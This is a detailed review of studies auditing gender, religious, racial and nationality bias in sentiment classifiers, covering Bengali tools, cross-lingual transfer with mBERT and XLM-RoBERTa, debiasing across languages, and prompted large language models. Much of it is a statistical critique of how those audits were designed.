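In November 2022, Das and colleagues searched GitHub and the Python Package Index, two sites where programmers share code, for Bengali sentiment tools. They found 33 and kept the 13 that worked or came with enough code, data and instructions to be rebuilt. Seven were neural networks and six were classical classifiers. Most came from one developer or a small team, and none of the documentation mentioned a check for bias. The results therefore describe tools that programmers could download at the time, not commercial products.

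Das and colleagues converted every tool's output to a score from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive) and compared the two groups with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test ranks the pairs by the size of the difference in score and checks whether the larger differences mostly go one way. Unlike the t-test in the English contest study, it does not require the differences to follow a bell curve, and these did not. They also split the data into ten parts, repeated each test on every part, and counted a bias as consistent only if at least eight of the ten results were significant.

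| Groups | Tools favouring the first | Tools favouring the second | No consistent bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Hindus and Muslims | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Bangladeshis and Indians | 10 | 2 | 1 |

Ten of the 13 tools scored Bangladeshi sentences higher, but the tools were nearly evenly split on the direction of gender and religious bias. Every tool had a consistent bias on at least one of nationality, gender and religion.

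A single example can mislead about the direction of a tool's bias. Das and colleagues found that one tool consistently gave Muslim sentences lower scores than Hindu ones across the whole test set. But the same tool scored "I talked to elder sister yesterday" at 0.99 with *apa*, the word Muslims use, and at 0.00003 with *didi*, the word Hindus use. That pair alone would suggest that the tool favours Muslims.

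The counts also do not measure the size of the biases, which appears only in charts. With this much data, even a tiny bias can count as consistent. Each tenth of the gender pairs contains about 2,500. If the differences had a standard deviation of 0.1, an average gap of about 0.008 would be enough for a paired t-test to reach significance in eight of the ten tenths. Some of the 13 tools may have gaps that no user would notice, although the sister example shows that a single sentence's score can move from one end of the scale to the other.

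Das and colleagues also found that sentences naming Bangladeshis or Indians scored lower than sentences that signalled the same nationality through dialect. They interpret this as a sign that the tools treat an openly stated identity as negative. The evidence is weak because the two sets contain unrelated sentences. One of their examples is about a film and the other is about water freezing in a glass. If the sentences that name a nationality are more often about wars or human rights abuses, they should score lower even if the tools are unbiased.

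### Nineteen datasets and two pre-trained models

The 13 tools differ in both training data and method, so the first audit could not separate their effects. For the second, Das and colleagues collected all 19 Bengali sentiment datasets they could find through Google Dataset Search in January 2024, with an average of about 16,400 labelled texts each. They used each dataset to fine-tune both mBERT, a pre-trained model that covers 104 languages, and BanglaBERT, a model pre-trained specifically for Bengali. They tested the resulting 38 systems with BIBED in much the same way as before.

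| Test | Consistently higher score for | mBERT | BanglaBERT | All 38 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Men | 12 | 11 | 23 (61%) |
| | Women | 5 | 4 | 9 (24%) |
| | Neither | 2 | 4 | 6 (16%) |
| Religion | Muslims | 11 | 12 | 23 (61%) |
| | Hindus | 7 | 2 | 9 (24%) |
| | Neither | 1 | 5 | 6 (16%) |
| Nationality | Bangladeshis | 12 | 7 | 19 (50%) |
| | Indians | 4 | 6 | 10 (26%) |
| | Neither | 3 | 6 | 9 (24%) |

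(The paper gives four BanglaBERT systems with no consistent religious bias, but lists five.)

The lean towards men is the opposite of what most English systems showed in the 2018 contest. BIBED's sentences may be part of the reason, because some come from a human rights organisation, while the English templates are mostly about personal feelings. A system could learn from complaints about violence that "woman" often appears in negative text. The lean towards Muslims shows that an audit built on Western assumptions could test for bias in the wrong direction.

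The clearest example of bias is a pair of emotionally neutral sentences that both mean "Water is an important element of the environment." The first uses পানি (*pani*), the usual word in Bangladesh, and the second জল (*jol*), the usual word in West Bengal. (Both papers swap the two words in their introductory sections but have them right in their results.) An mBERT system trained on dataset D1 scored the *pani* sentence 0.976, which it labelled positive, and the *jol* sentence 0.106, which it labelled negative.

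Das and colleagues call this a nationality bias, but the choice between the two words also varies with religion. Many Muslims in West Bengal say *pani*, and many Hindus in Bangladesh say *jol*. Systems that react to these words may be reacting to signs of religion as much as nationality, and a test that swaps only the word cannot separate the two.

### The same data with a different model

Across the 19 datasets, two systems trained on the same dataset often favoured different groups, which suggests that the bias does not come from the dataset alone. With datasets D1 and D6, mBERT favoured women and BanglaBERT favoured men. With D19, mBERT favoured Indians and BanglaBERT favoured Bangladeshis.

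In 37 cases across the three tests, the mBERT and BanglaBERT systems trained on the same dataset both had a consistent bias. They favoured the same group in 25 cases and opposite groups in 12. Because most systems favoured men, Muslims and Bangladeshis, about 22 matches would be expected even if the dataset had no effect on the direction of the bias. The 25 matches are therefore weak evidence that the data influences the direction. Knowing which group an mBERT system favours is little help in predicting the bias of a BanglaBERT system trained on the same data.

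Das and colleagues conclude that bias emerges from the combination of model and data. Another possible cause is chance, since Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that the random starting values of training can also change a system's bias. Das and colleagues trained one system for each combination, so some of the 12 reversals might also have appeared between two mBERT systems trained on the same data from different starting values. Training each combination five times would show how many of the reversals are due to the pre-trained model.

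In either case, a developer can't call a Bengali dataset "fair" and expect the label to hold for every system trained on it. Each finished system needs its own audit, and another after the developer changes the model.

### Was BanglaBERT less biased?

Das and colleagues found that BanglaBERT generally produced less biased systems than mBERT. How well the evidence supports this depends on the measure.

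BanglaBERT had no consistent bias in 15 of the 57 tests (19 datasets times three identities), compared with six for mBERT. In 19 tests, exactly one of the models had no consistent bias, and in 14 of those it was BanglaBERT. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the result is only suggestive. BanglaBERT's advantage was larger on labels, where the two groups got significantly different shares of positive and negative labels in 23 tests for mBERT and seven for BanglaBERT.

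The size of the differences gives another picture. The audit includes a pairwise comparison metric, which grows as the scores for the two groups move apart. Its values run as high as 180, so they are probably totals over many pairs, since an average of scores between 0 and 1 could not exceed 1. These are the averages over the 19 datasets:

| Identity | mBERT | BanglaBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 60 | 63 |
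| Religion | 37 | 44 |
| Nationality | 50 | 41 |

By this measure, BanglaBERT was better only on nationality. The results may differ because BanglaBERT's scores also changed when the identity changed, but less often in the same direction, so the differences partly cancelled out. BanglaBERT would then be fairer on average but not much more reliable for any single sentence. Two models in one language are not enough to show whether single-language models are generally fairer than multilingual ones.

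### Comparing labels or comparing scores

The second audit's two kinds of test gave very different results. When Das and colleagues compared scores, 32 of the 38 systems were biased on gender, 32 on religion and 29 on nationality, or 76% to 84%. (The paper gives the upper figure as 85% because it adds rounded percentages.) When they compared labels, nine were biased on gender, 12 on religion and nine on nationality, or 24% to 32%.

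Some of this difference is unavoidable. If a system scores every sentence about a man 0.90 and its counterpart about a woman 0.85, both get a positive label, so the 0.05 gap in every pair is visible only in the scores.

The label test was also weak. Das and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which compares the total numbers of positive and negative labels for the two groups and ignores which sentences are paired. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, the man's sentence is labelled positive 500 times and the woman's 470 times, and that the labels differ in only 30 pairs, always in the man's favor. An unbiased system would favor the same gender in all 30 less than once in 100 million tries, but the chi-squared test treats the sentences as unrelated and returns a p-value of about 0.18, which is not significant. A test that used the pairs would probably have found bias in more of the 38 systems.

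Das and colleagues recommend comparing scores because it is more sensitive. That is good advice for a researcher looking for any sign of bias, but sensitivity can be a drawback for someone deciding whether to deploy a system, since thousands of pairs can make a trivial gap statistically significant. The choice should depend on how the product uses the output. A dashboard that reports the share of negative comments changes only when a label changes, while a ranking by average score is affected by every small difference in scores.

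Das and colleagues also recorded which group had the higher share of positive labels in each tenth of the test set. A lead of one sentence counts the same as a lead of 500, so a group can lead in all ten tenths without being strongly favoured. With dataset D11, BanglaBERT labelled Muslim sentences positive more often in eight of the ten tenths, yet its gap in scores between religious groups was one of the smallest in the study. A contingency table would have shown how many labels changed and in which direction.

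### Do developers pass on their own biases?

In both audits, Das and colleagues asked the developers of Bengali sentiment software about their gender, religion and nationality and tested whether these were related to the direction of the software's bias. Most developers who answered were male, Muslim and Bangladeshi. Das and colleagues suggest that few were Indian because Bengali is the national language of Bangladesh, where the state supports research on it, while researchers in India tend to treat it as one of many Indian languages.

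Neither audit found a significant link for gender (p = 0.23 in the first audit and 0.77 in the second), religion (0.15 and 0.27) or nationality (0.66 and 1.0). Almost nothing can be concluded from these results, because too few developers responded and those who did were too similar.

In the second audit, the developers of 12 of the 19 datasets replied, which covers 24 systems:

- All of them were Bangladeshi. Without any Indian developers to compare them with, the test could not have found a link, and its p-value of 1.0 contains no information.
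- None of the datasets came from Hindus alone or from a team that included one. The religion test compares 22 systems built on data from Muslim developers with two systems, both trained on the single dataset whose developers included an agnostic.
- Women developed two or three of the 12 datasets (the paper's tables disagree on one). Even if half of the six systems trained on women's data had favoured women, against four of the 18 trained on men's, the p-value would have been about 0.2.

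In the first audit, developers of seven of the 13 tools replied. The two tools with Hindu developers both favoured Hindus. Of the five with Muslim developers, two favoured Muslims, one favoured Hindus and two had no consistent bias. This roughly fits the idea that developers pass on their own leanings, but seven tools are too few to show it. Even a perfect match, with all seven tools favouring their developers' religious group, would occur by chance one time in 21.

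The overall results of the second audit also leave the question open. Most of the 38 systems favoured men and Muslims, and half favoured Bangladeshis. Most of the developers belong to these groups and could have influenced the results, but the bias could equally come from the texts, if Bangladeshis wrote most of them, or from what mBERT and BanglaBERT learned in pre-training.

The developer's identity may also be the wrong thing to examine, because the developer chooses the sources and writes the instructions, but other people write the comments and often others label them. A stronger test would have Hindu and Muslim annotators from both countries label the same Bengali comments, train one system on each group's labels and compare the results on BIBED. *Beyond Systematic Bias* did the first step with men and women in Portuguese. Suitable Bengali text might resemble the 7,340 YouTube comments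 on gender controversies that *Cross-Lingual Probing and Community-Grounded Analysis of Gender Bias in Low-Resource Bengali* (2026) uses to test bias detectors, with comments on religion and nationality added.

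## Does borrowing data or models from other languages bring in bias?

Developers need thousands of labelled texts to fine-tune a sentiment system, and few languages have them. The Amazon review corpus used in the 2023 audits covers only English, Japanese, German, French, Chinese and Spanish. A company that wants to score reviews in Thai has to pay people to label Thai reviews or borrow labels from another language.

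To borrow labels, a developer typically takes a network pre-trained on about a hundred languages, such as mBERT, fine-tunes it on English reviews and uses it directly on Thai ones. Researchers call this zero-shot cross-lingual transfer because the system has seen no labelled examples in the target language. It can work because such a network tends to represent "terrible" and its Thai equivalent with similar numbers, so an output layer that scores one as negative will score the other as negative too. Prejudice could spread the same way. If English text gave "Arab" a negative association, the German *Araber* could acquire it.

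### Three systems that separate the causes

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested for this in *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, using the test sentences from *Bias Beyond English*. They compared three systems in each language:

| System | Pre-training text | Labelled reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Single-language | The target language | 200,000 in the target language |
| Multilingual with local labels | About 100 languages | 200,000 in the target language |
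| Multilingual with English labels | About 100 languages | About 2.2 million in English |

Developers rarely build the system in the middle row, since anyone with local labels could use a single-language model. It is included to separate the effect of multilingual pre-training from that of English labels. If the mean score gap is 0.05 for the single-language system, 0.20 for the multilingual system with local labels and 0.25 for the one with English labels, then multilingual pre-training has added 0.15 to the gap and the English labels 0.05.

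There are 11 times as many English labels as local ones, so a difference between the two multilingual systems could come from the amount of data rather than language. When the target language is English, both systems learn from English labels, so language cannot explain any difference between them.

### Results by language

| Language | Gender bias of multilingual systems, and main cause of the change | Race or migrant bias with borrowed model and labels |
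|---|---|---|
| Japanese | More (pre-training) | Little change |
| Chinese | More (English labels) | No test |
| German | Less (pre-training) | Much more, because of pre-training |
| Spanish | Less (pre-training) | More, because of English labels |
| English | More (pre-training) | Little change |

The largest change was in the German race test. The multilingual system with local labels gave many sentences about immigrants the lowest possible score. English labels reduced the gap, but it was still larger than the single-language system's. In many of the remaining errors, the multilingual system gave the unmarked sentence a 5 and the sentence about an immigrant a 1.

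In Chinese, the average gender gap was about as large with English labels as in the single-language system, but in the opposite direction. The average doesn't show that individual errors also became larger. The single-language system's errors usually moved a label by one step, while with English labels they often moved it from one end of the scale to the other. In Japanese, the single-language system had almost no gender gap, while both multilingual systems clearly scored men's sentences lower than women's.

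Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had not expected borrowing to increase racial bias, because prejudices about race differ more between cultures than prejudices about gender do. They suggest that the effect may depend on how much the cultures overlap. English text is unlikely to contain much prejudice against Okinawans, but hostility to Arabs appears in text in several Western languages.

This fits the Japanese and German results better than the Spanish one. If the migrant names in the Spanish test resemble those stigmatised in the Chilean survey, such as Kevin and Justin, any prejudice against them is unlikely to have come from American reviewers.

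### Does grammatical gender explain the gender results?

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used grammar to predict the direction of the gender results. In languages with gender agreement, a network has to track gender to fill in missing words. For example, completing "Ella está ___" with *cansada* ("tired") rather than *cansado* depends on the subject being a woman. Earlier research had found that agreement increases the gender information inside a network, and that networks with more gender information tend to be more biased.

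A multilingual network uses the same layers for all its languages, which leads to a prediction about gender bias. Bias should rise in Japanese, which has no gender agreement, because the model would gain gender information from languages like Spanish. Bias should fall in Spanish because it would share layers with languages that rarely mark gender. The results matched this prediction in all five languages, with multilingual models showing more gender bias in English, Chinese and Japanese and less in Spanish and German.

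If each language were equally likely to go either way, all five predictions would be correct by chance about 3% of the time (1 in 32). However, Chinese and German are weak support. In Chinese, most of the change came from the English labels, while the hypothesis is about pre-training. German marks gender on articles and on adjectives before a noun, but an adjective after "is" has the same form for men and women. If German counted as a language with weak agreement, four of the five predictions would be correct, and at least four would be correct by chance 19% of the time.

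Research on other kinds of software conflicts with the hypothesis. *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2020) recommends aligning word embeddings to a language rich in grammatical gender to reduce gender bias, whereas the hypothesis predicts that contact with such languages increases bias elsewhere. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) covers models that match images with captions. Adding languages increased these models' bias most where text was scarce and where grammatical gender was pervasive, but the hypothesis predicts a decrease where grammatical gender is pervasive.

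The gender results also conflict with the paper's main conclusion. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues write that systems with a borrowed model and English labels had "equal or greater bias" than single-language systems, yet they report less gender bias for multilingual models in Spanish and German. Both findings could hold if the improvement applies only to multilingual systems with local labels, but English labels would then have to cancel it. If multilingual pre-training cut a gap from 0.10 to 0.02, English labels would have to add at least 0.08, and they attribute the larger change in both languages to pre-training. The abstract's claim that cross-lingual systems "usually" become more biased is easier to defend.

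### Other differences between the systems

In this three-way comparison, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained the multilingual models with a learning rate 100 times larger than that of the single-language models. The learning rate sets how much training adjusts a network after each batch of examples, and large adjustments can overwrite what the network learned in pre-training. Part of the change attributed to multilingual text may therefore come from the higher learning rate.

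Low accuracy is another possible cause. The system with English labels had the best F1 score in the study, 0.69, but that score was measured on English reviews. The paper gives no score for it on Japanese, Chinese, German or Spanish reviews, where it was probably less accurate. A system that is less accurate on Chinese will misjudge one sentence of a pair more often, which could produce the extreme jumps in the Chinese results without any prejudice.

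The models also divide words differently. BERT models split rare words into pieces from a fixed list. The single-language models have lists of 30,000 to 32,000 pieces, while mBERT has 120,000 for about a hundred languages. Each piece uses 768 parameters, so mBERT's extra 90,000 pieces add about 69 million, the whole difference in size between the models (179 million against 110 million). Its text-processing layers are no larger, although they handle far more languages. German builds long words and changes their endings, so a shared list may break up many of them. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues mention this as a possible cause but did not test it.

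### Smaller models and repeated training runs

Distilled versions of the borrowed systems had less racial bias than the undistilled versions, but significantly more gender bias in German, Spanish and Chinese. In single-language systems, distillation tended to reduce gender bias.

Distillation lowered F1 only slightly, by about one point on average and from 0.69 to 0.68 for the borrowed system. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues therefore suggest considering a distilled model even when computing power is not a concern. For a company that borrows its labels, this advice is reasonable for racial bias but doubtful for gender bias.

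Equally accurate training runs of the same system differed in bias, probably because fine-tuning only trains a network to rate reviews correctly, and product reviews rarely mention a Turkish man or a Korean woman. Many sets of network weights rate the reviews equally well but score the test sentences differently. Random starting values and random choices during training determine which weights a run ends up with.

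The smaller differences in the study are hard to interpret because the charts show how much the gap varies between sentence pairs but not between runs. A modest rise in gender bias after switching to a multilingual model could be within the variation among five runs of the same model. The German race result is large enough that chance probably doesn't explain it. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues released their models, including versions saved during training, so other researchers can measure the variation between runs.

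### Five languages and four kinds of identity

In *Comparing Biases and the Impact of Multilingual Training across Multiple Languages*, Levy, John and colleagues (2023) studied English, Italian, Chinese, Hebrew and Spanish. They used sentences like "Everyone hates Jewish women" and "This summit is a wonderful event to celebrate Hispanic men", which name five racial groups, six religious groups (including atheists), 17 nationalities and two genders. Human translators translated the English sentences into the other languages, and separate native speakers checked the translations. Every English sentence specifies a man or a woman to avoid ambiguity in translation.

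Levy and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa on labelled text from five languages. The models return the probability that a sentence is positive, from 0 to 1. On 187 film subtitles with translations in all five languages, accuracy ranged from 72% to 82% except in Hebrew, where it was 63% for mBERT and 69% for XLM-RoBERTa. They therefore analysed Hebrew separately.

Scores differed significantly between races, between religions and between nationalities in every language. Often the groups that dominate a language's culture came out ahead:

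- **Nationality:** Nationalities from countries where the language is official scored above average. With mBERT, sentences about Italian women scored 0.118 above the average for all nationalities in Italian and 0.013 below it in English. Israelis scored above average in Hebrew.
- **Religion:** With XLM-RoBERTa, other religions scored 0.05 to 0.12 lower than the majority religion in the four more accurate languages. Levy and colleagues defined the majority religion as the one that the language's Wikipedia mentions most. This was Buddhism for Chinese, Judaism for Hebrew and Christianity for the rest.

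Some patterns held across languages. In the four more accurate languages, both models scored Americans and Canadians above average and Russians below it. Sentences with "Black" scored below average in all five languages, by up to 0.15, while those with "African American" tended to score above average. Changing the label for a group can therefore reverse an audit's result.

Levy and colleagues found no significant gap between men and women in sentences that mentioned only gender, but there were just 54 of these. In sentences that also named a race, religion or nationality, the scores for men and women differed significantly in many languages.

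### Mixing languages in fine-tuning

To test the effect of borrowing data, Levy and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT on one language at a time and compared these models with one fine-tuned on all five languages. They measured the spread between groups by calculating the standard deviation of the groups' scores for each template, then averaging over templates. If a template's scores for three religions are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, its spread is about 0.08.

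The table shows the spread after fine-tuning on one language and then on all five, averaged over the sentences about women and men:

| Language | Race | Religion | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.05 → 0.04 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 0.04 → 0.05 |
| Spanish | 0.07 → 0.10 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.08 → 0.12 |
| Chinese | 0.09 → 0.10 | 0.05 → 0.10 | 0.04 → 0.09 |
| Italian | 0.09 → 0.07 | 0.09 → 0.10 | 0.06 → 0.10 |
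| Hebrew | 0.10 → 0.15 | 0.16 → 0.23 | 0.08 → 0.18 |

The spread grew everywhere except for race in English and Italian. In Hebrew, the spread between nationalities more than doubled.

Some of this comes from what the labelled texts were about. The English, Spanish and Chinese data were Amazon reviews, the Hebrew data were comments on politicians' Facebook pages, and the Italian data were tweets and hotel reviews. A system fine-tuned on all of this data therefore learned about Israeli politics as well as Hebrew. When Levy and colleagues used only the three languages with Amazon reviews, adding languages changed the predicted scores less. The data also contained twice as many positive texts as negative, which pushed some systems towards positive scores. Balancing the labels reduced this skew.

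Levy and colleagues also pre-trained their own BERT models on Wikipedia, some on a single language and some on all five. They then fine-tuned each on one language, so that only the pre-training differed. The spread was larger with multilingual pre-training in 14 of 30 comparisons, smaller in 15 and the same in one. It was larger in all six Italian comparisons and smaller in five of the six English ones.

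Levy and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, who attribute most of the increase in bias to pre-training, but the two studies changed different things. Levy and colleagues controlled the source of the text and the training settings, but used only five languages. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used published models, which are closer to what companies deploy but also differ in their pre-training text. The controlled experiment is better evidence about whether mixing languages is harmful in itself, and it suggests that mixing does not consistently increase or reduce bias.

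### Imported prejudice or a reaction to unfamiliar words?

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues do not determine whether stereotypes transferred between languages or whether some by-product of multilingual training raised the bias scores. There is evidence for both explanations.

Stereotypes can cross languages inside a model. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) describes work by Cao and colleagues (2024) in which stereotypes from one language influenced a multilingual model's output in others. Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *EuroGEST*, tested 24 multilingual models in 30 European languages and found that the strongest stereotypes in all of them were that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are leaders, strong, tough and professional. However, these stereotypes may be common to European cultures, so the models could have learned them from each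 language's own text.

Other studies suggest that most stereotypes in a model are specific to particular languages. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) searched three models for patterns of internal activity linked to stereotypes. They switched the patterns off one at a time and measured the effect in English, Spanish and Dutch. Only 6% to 18% of the patterns had similar effects in all three languages. The true share may be higher, because many of the effects were close to zero and noise can make such small effects look inconsistent across languages.

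The model that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used, mBERT, is also unlikely to contain gender stereotypes. *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* (2023) tested multilingual models for such stereotypes in English and Slavic languages, and only mBERT showed few or none. It could still have racial biases, which that test does not cover.

Multilingual training can make a model look less stereotyped. In *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?*, Nie, Fromm and colleagues (2024) trained six models from scratch, each on 52 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained five on one language each and the sixth on equal parts of English, German, French, Italian and Spanish. The multilingual model was less biased in every language on translated versions of two American stereotype tests.

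But the multilingual model was also weaker. On a reading test with four options per question, where guessing gives 25%, it scored 27% to 30%, while the single-language models scored 32% to 35%. A model that understands less has less to base a stereotype on. *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious* (2021) gives the same explanation for the low stereotype scores of earlier multilingual models, and adds that stereotypes from different cultures may conflict and weaken each other.

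None of these stereotype tests measures sentiment scores. Barriere and Cifuentes (2024), in *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, cite research showing that a pre-trained model's bias poorly predicts its bias after fine-tuning. Their own study is more relevant because it tests a multilingual sentiment classifier that people download millions of times a month. They took 8,891 English tweets and replaced the names with common names from different countries. Indian names lowered the scores about twice as much as American names did.

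Barriere and Cifuentes then compared the scores with perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. In tweets machine-translated into Basque and Maori, which they treat as unknown to the model, more surprising texts tended to get more negative labels (correlations of 0.25 and 0.35). When versions of the same English tweet differed only in the name, those with more surprising names were also more likely to be labeled negative. That correlation was 0.11, so familiarity explains only a small part of the differences between names.

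A tendency to score unfamiliar words as negative would still account for several of the results above. In a race test, the word for a minority is rarer than the unmarked form, so the minority would always score lower, as it did on average. Borrowing would widen the gap where the multilingual model was trained on less text in the target language than the single-language model. The explanation also fits the results for religion in Levy and colleagues' study, where the "majority" religion is by definition the most familiar. It cannot explain why Russians, whom news and encyclopedias mention very often, scored below average in four languages. Hostile text about Russia is a more likely cause.

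Both mechanisms probably contribute, and they call for different remedies. If a German system rates *Türken* more negatively because the word is rare in its data, more German text that mentions Turks in ordinary contexts should help. If it has learned to associate the word with contempt, developers need to remove that association.

### Removing bias in one language to reduce it in others

Most tools for reducing bias exist only in English, so researchers have asked whether a correction made in English carries over to other languages. The idea predates the findings above, and some researchers even saw multilingual models as a remedy for bias. *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) notes that in 2021 Ahn and Oh proposed using mBERT to reduce ethnic bias.

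Zhou and Lu (2025), in a different paper that is also called *Bias Beyond English*, applied three methods to XLM-RoBERTa using only English text:

- Counterfactual data augmentation continues the training on text with swapped identity words, such as "businesswoman" for "businessman".
- Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during further training, so that it depends less on any single association.
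- SentenceDebias finds the direction in which the network's internal numbers move when an identity word changes, and removes movement in that direction from every sentence.

They then measured how much a bias score fell in each language:

| Language | Data augmentation | Dropout | SentenceDebias |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13% | 10% | 22% |
| Chinese | 5% | 3% | 38% |
| Russian | 6% | 5% | 24% |
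| Thai | 4% | 5% | 34% |
| Indonesian | 5% | 5% | 23% |

The methods that retrain the network helped mostly in English. SentenceDebias worked at least as well in the other languages, which suggests that the network represents a change of identity in a similar way across languages. But the score may overstate how well SentenceDebias works. It counts any difference between the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences in a pair, whether or not the difference fits a stereotype, and SentenceDebias directly removes some of what distinguishes the two. The sentences are also machine translations of an American test, so the results provide little evidence about prejudices specific to Thailand or Indonesia.

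Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space*, are less optimistic about applying such methods directly, citing earlier studies in which the methods had limited effect across languages. They first trained a small additional network on translated TED talks so that sentences with the same meaning in English, French, German and Dutch had nearly the same representation. Removing bias from this shared representation worked significantly better than applying the methods directly in all four languages, and carried over better between them. All four are European languages with plenty of text, and the method needs translated text, which is hard to find for many other languages.

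Correcting a model in English can also make it worse in other languages. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, fine-tuned chatbot models on English text to make them less biased or less abusive, and tested the results in up to 20 languages. The improvements carried over, but less so to languages with little pre-training data. The models often became worse at writing in languages other than English. In one example, a model stopped giving an abusive answer to a German prompt but no longer answered in German. A sentiment classifier only returns a score, so a similar loss would show up as lower accuracy in the target language, which a developer could not measure without labelled data in that language.

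Neither Zhou and Lu nor Neplenbroek and colleagues tested whether their corrections reduce a sentiment system's mean score gap. The models that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues released would make this fairly easy to check. Someone could apply SentenceDebias to the multilingual German system, rerun the race test, and see whether sentences about immigrants still get the lowest score.

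## Do large language models show the same biases?

Large language models prompted to label sentiment also give different answers when only the name in a sentence changes. In the few multilingual tests, they scored women slightly higher than men and non-Western names lower than Western ones, much as most English systems did in 2018. But these tests mostly used politicians' names or mixed people with food and places, and their gender figures combine all the languages. Most evidence on how bias differs between languages comes from other tasks, such as police dispatch and salary advice.

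### Classifying by instruction

A prompted model continues a text piece by piece, giving every possible next piece a probability, and the instruction makes a sentiment label the most likely continuation. It has no output layer trained on labelled reviews. In *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification*, Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to label 500 French and 500 Japanese Amazon reviews as positive or negative in a single word. Each model got 95% to 97% right. The sample left out three-star reviews, which are probably the hardest.

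In French, the models mislabelled 14 to 21 of the 250 positive reviews but only two of the 250 negative ones, often because a satisfied customer also mentioned a problem. In Japanese, the two kinds of error were closer to balanced. Rajiv and colleagues did not vary anyone's identity, so these errors do not show gender or racial bias, and a general lean towards "negative" would affect both sentences of a counterfactual pair. Still, a name could most easily change the label in mixed reviews like these.

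The probabilities reveal more than the label. If "positive" counts as 3, "neutral" as 2 and "negative" as 1, the score is

Score = 3 × P(positive) + 2 × P(neutral) + 1 × P(negative).

Probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 give a score of 2.4, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give 2.5, but the label is "positive" in both cases. As with the Bengali systems, comparing only the labels would hide this difference. However, some commercial services do not provide the probabilities.

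### What an auditor has to control

An audit of a prompted model tests the prompt as well as the model. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, compared four prompts, which varied in whether they included worked examples and whether the labels were words or numbers. Examples raised the average size of the bias from 0.074 to 0.092, and numerical labels raised it from 0.076 to 0.088, but no prompt reversed its direction. Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, got less stable results. They had 17 models label Bengali comments for hate speech, and small changes in the instruction often changed the labels.

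Hasan and colleagues also told the models to take on the identity of a woman, a man or a member of some other group before labeling the comments, and the labels could change with the identity. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) describes a similar test in which models predicted emotions after being assigned a nationality and a gender. Adding a gender improved predictions mainly where it fitted a stereotype, such as anger for men or sadness for women. A developer who opens a prompt with "You are a Kenyan woman" may therefore introduce a bias that an audit with a neutral prompt would miss.

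The instruction and the text can also be in different languages. For example, a company might write its instruction in English and attach Thai reviews. In 2026, Elbouanani and colleagues translated the instruction, the labels and the sentences together, so their results cannot show which of the three matters.

A model's answers can vary from run to run because it usually picks each next piece of text at random, according to the probabilities it assigns. Suppose it labels a sentence "positive" in 60% of runs and "neutral" in 40%. Two runs on that sentence will disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, and an auditor who ran each sentence of a pair once could mistake this for bias. Setting the model's "temperature" to zero makes it choose the likeliest label and removes most of the variation. If the product runs at a higher temperature, the auditor should average many runs of each sentence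 and compare the gap between the paired sentences with the gap between two sets of runs on identical sentences.

The Equity Evaluation Corpus has been public since 2018, so a model's pre-training text may include its sentences and papers that explain their purpose. A model could learn to score "Latoya feels angry" and "Heather feels angry" alike from that text and still be biased on new sentences. The 2026 audit avoided this problem by having GPT-5.1 write about 1,000 new sentences per task.

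### The English corpus on four small models

In *No LLM is Free From Bias*, Kumar, Urlana and colleagues (2025) gave the corpus to four small models and had them rate the intensity of the emotion from 1 to 100. All four gave slightly higher scores to sentences about women. The racial differences varied by model. Mistral-7B scored European American names higher, while Phi-3.5 scored African American names higher on every emotion. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored African American names higher for anger and fear but lower for joy and sadness.

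Most of the 2018 systems showed a racial gap in the same direction, but the direction varies among these four models. This is weak evidence of a change because the models are few and small. The smallest, TinyLlama, gave mostly unusable answers on several of the study's other tests.

### Politicians' names in six languages

The closest study to a multilingual audit of prompted sentiment analysis is *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, by Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025). They inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news, a third each positive, neutral and negative. Each sentence had a version for men and one for women, with matching pronouns. Seven models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-4o mini, labelled the sentiment towards the politician in English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, producing nearly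 25 million labels.

They measured inconsistency with entropy. For each sentence, the entropy is the sum of −p × ln(p) over the three labels, where p is the share of names that get each label. It is zero if every name gets the same label, and 0.33 if 90% of names get "neutral" and 10% "negative". The inconsistency was above zero for every model in every language. Entropy does not show which names scored lower, so they also compared average scores by political alignment. Politicians on the left and centre scored higher than those on the right and far right, and the gaps were wider in English, French and Spanish than in the other three languages.

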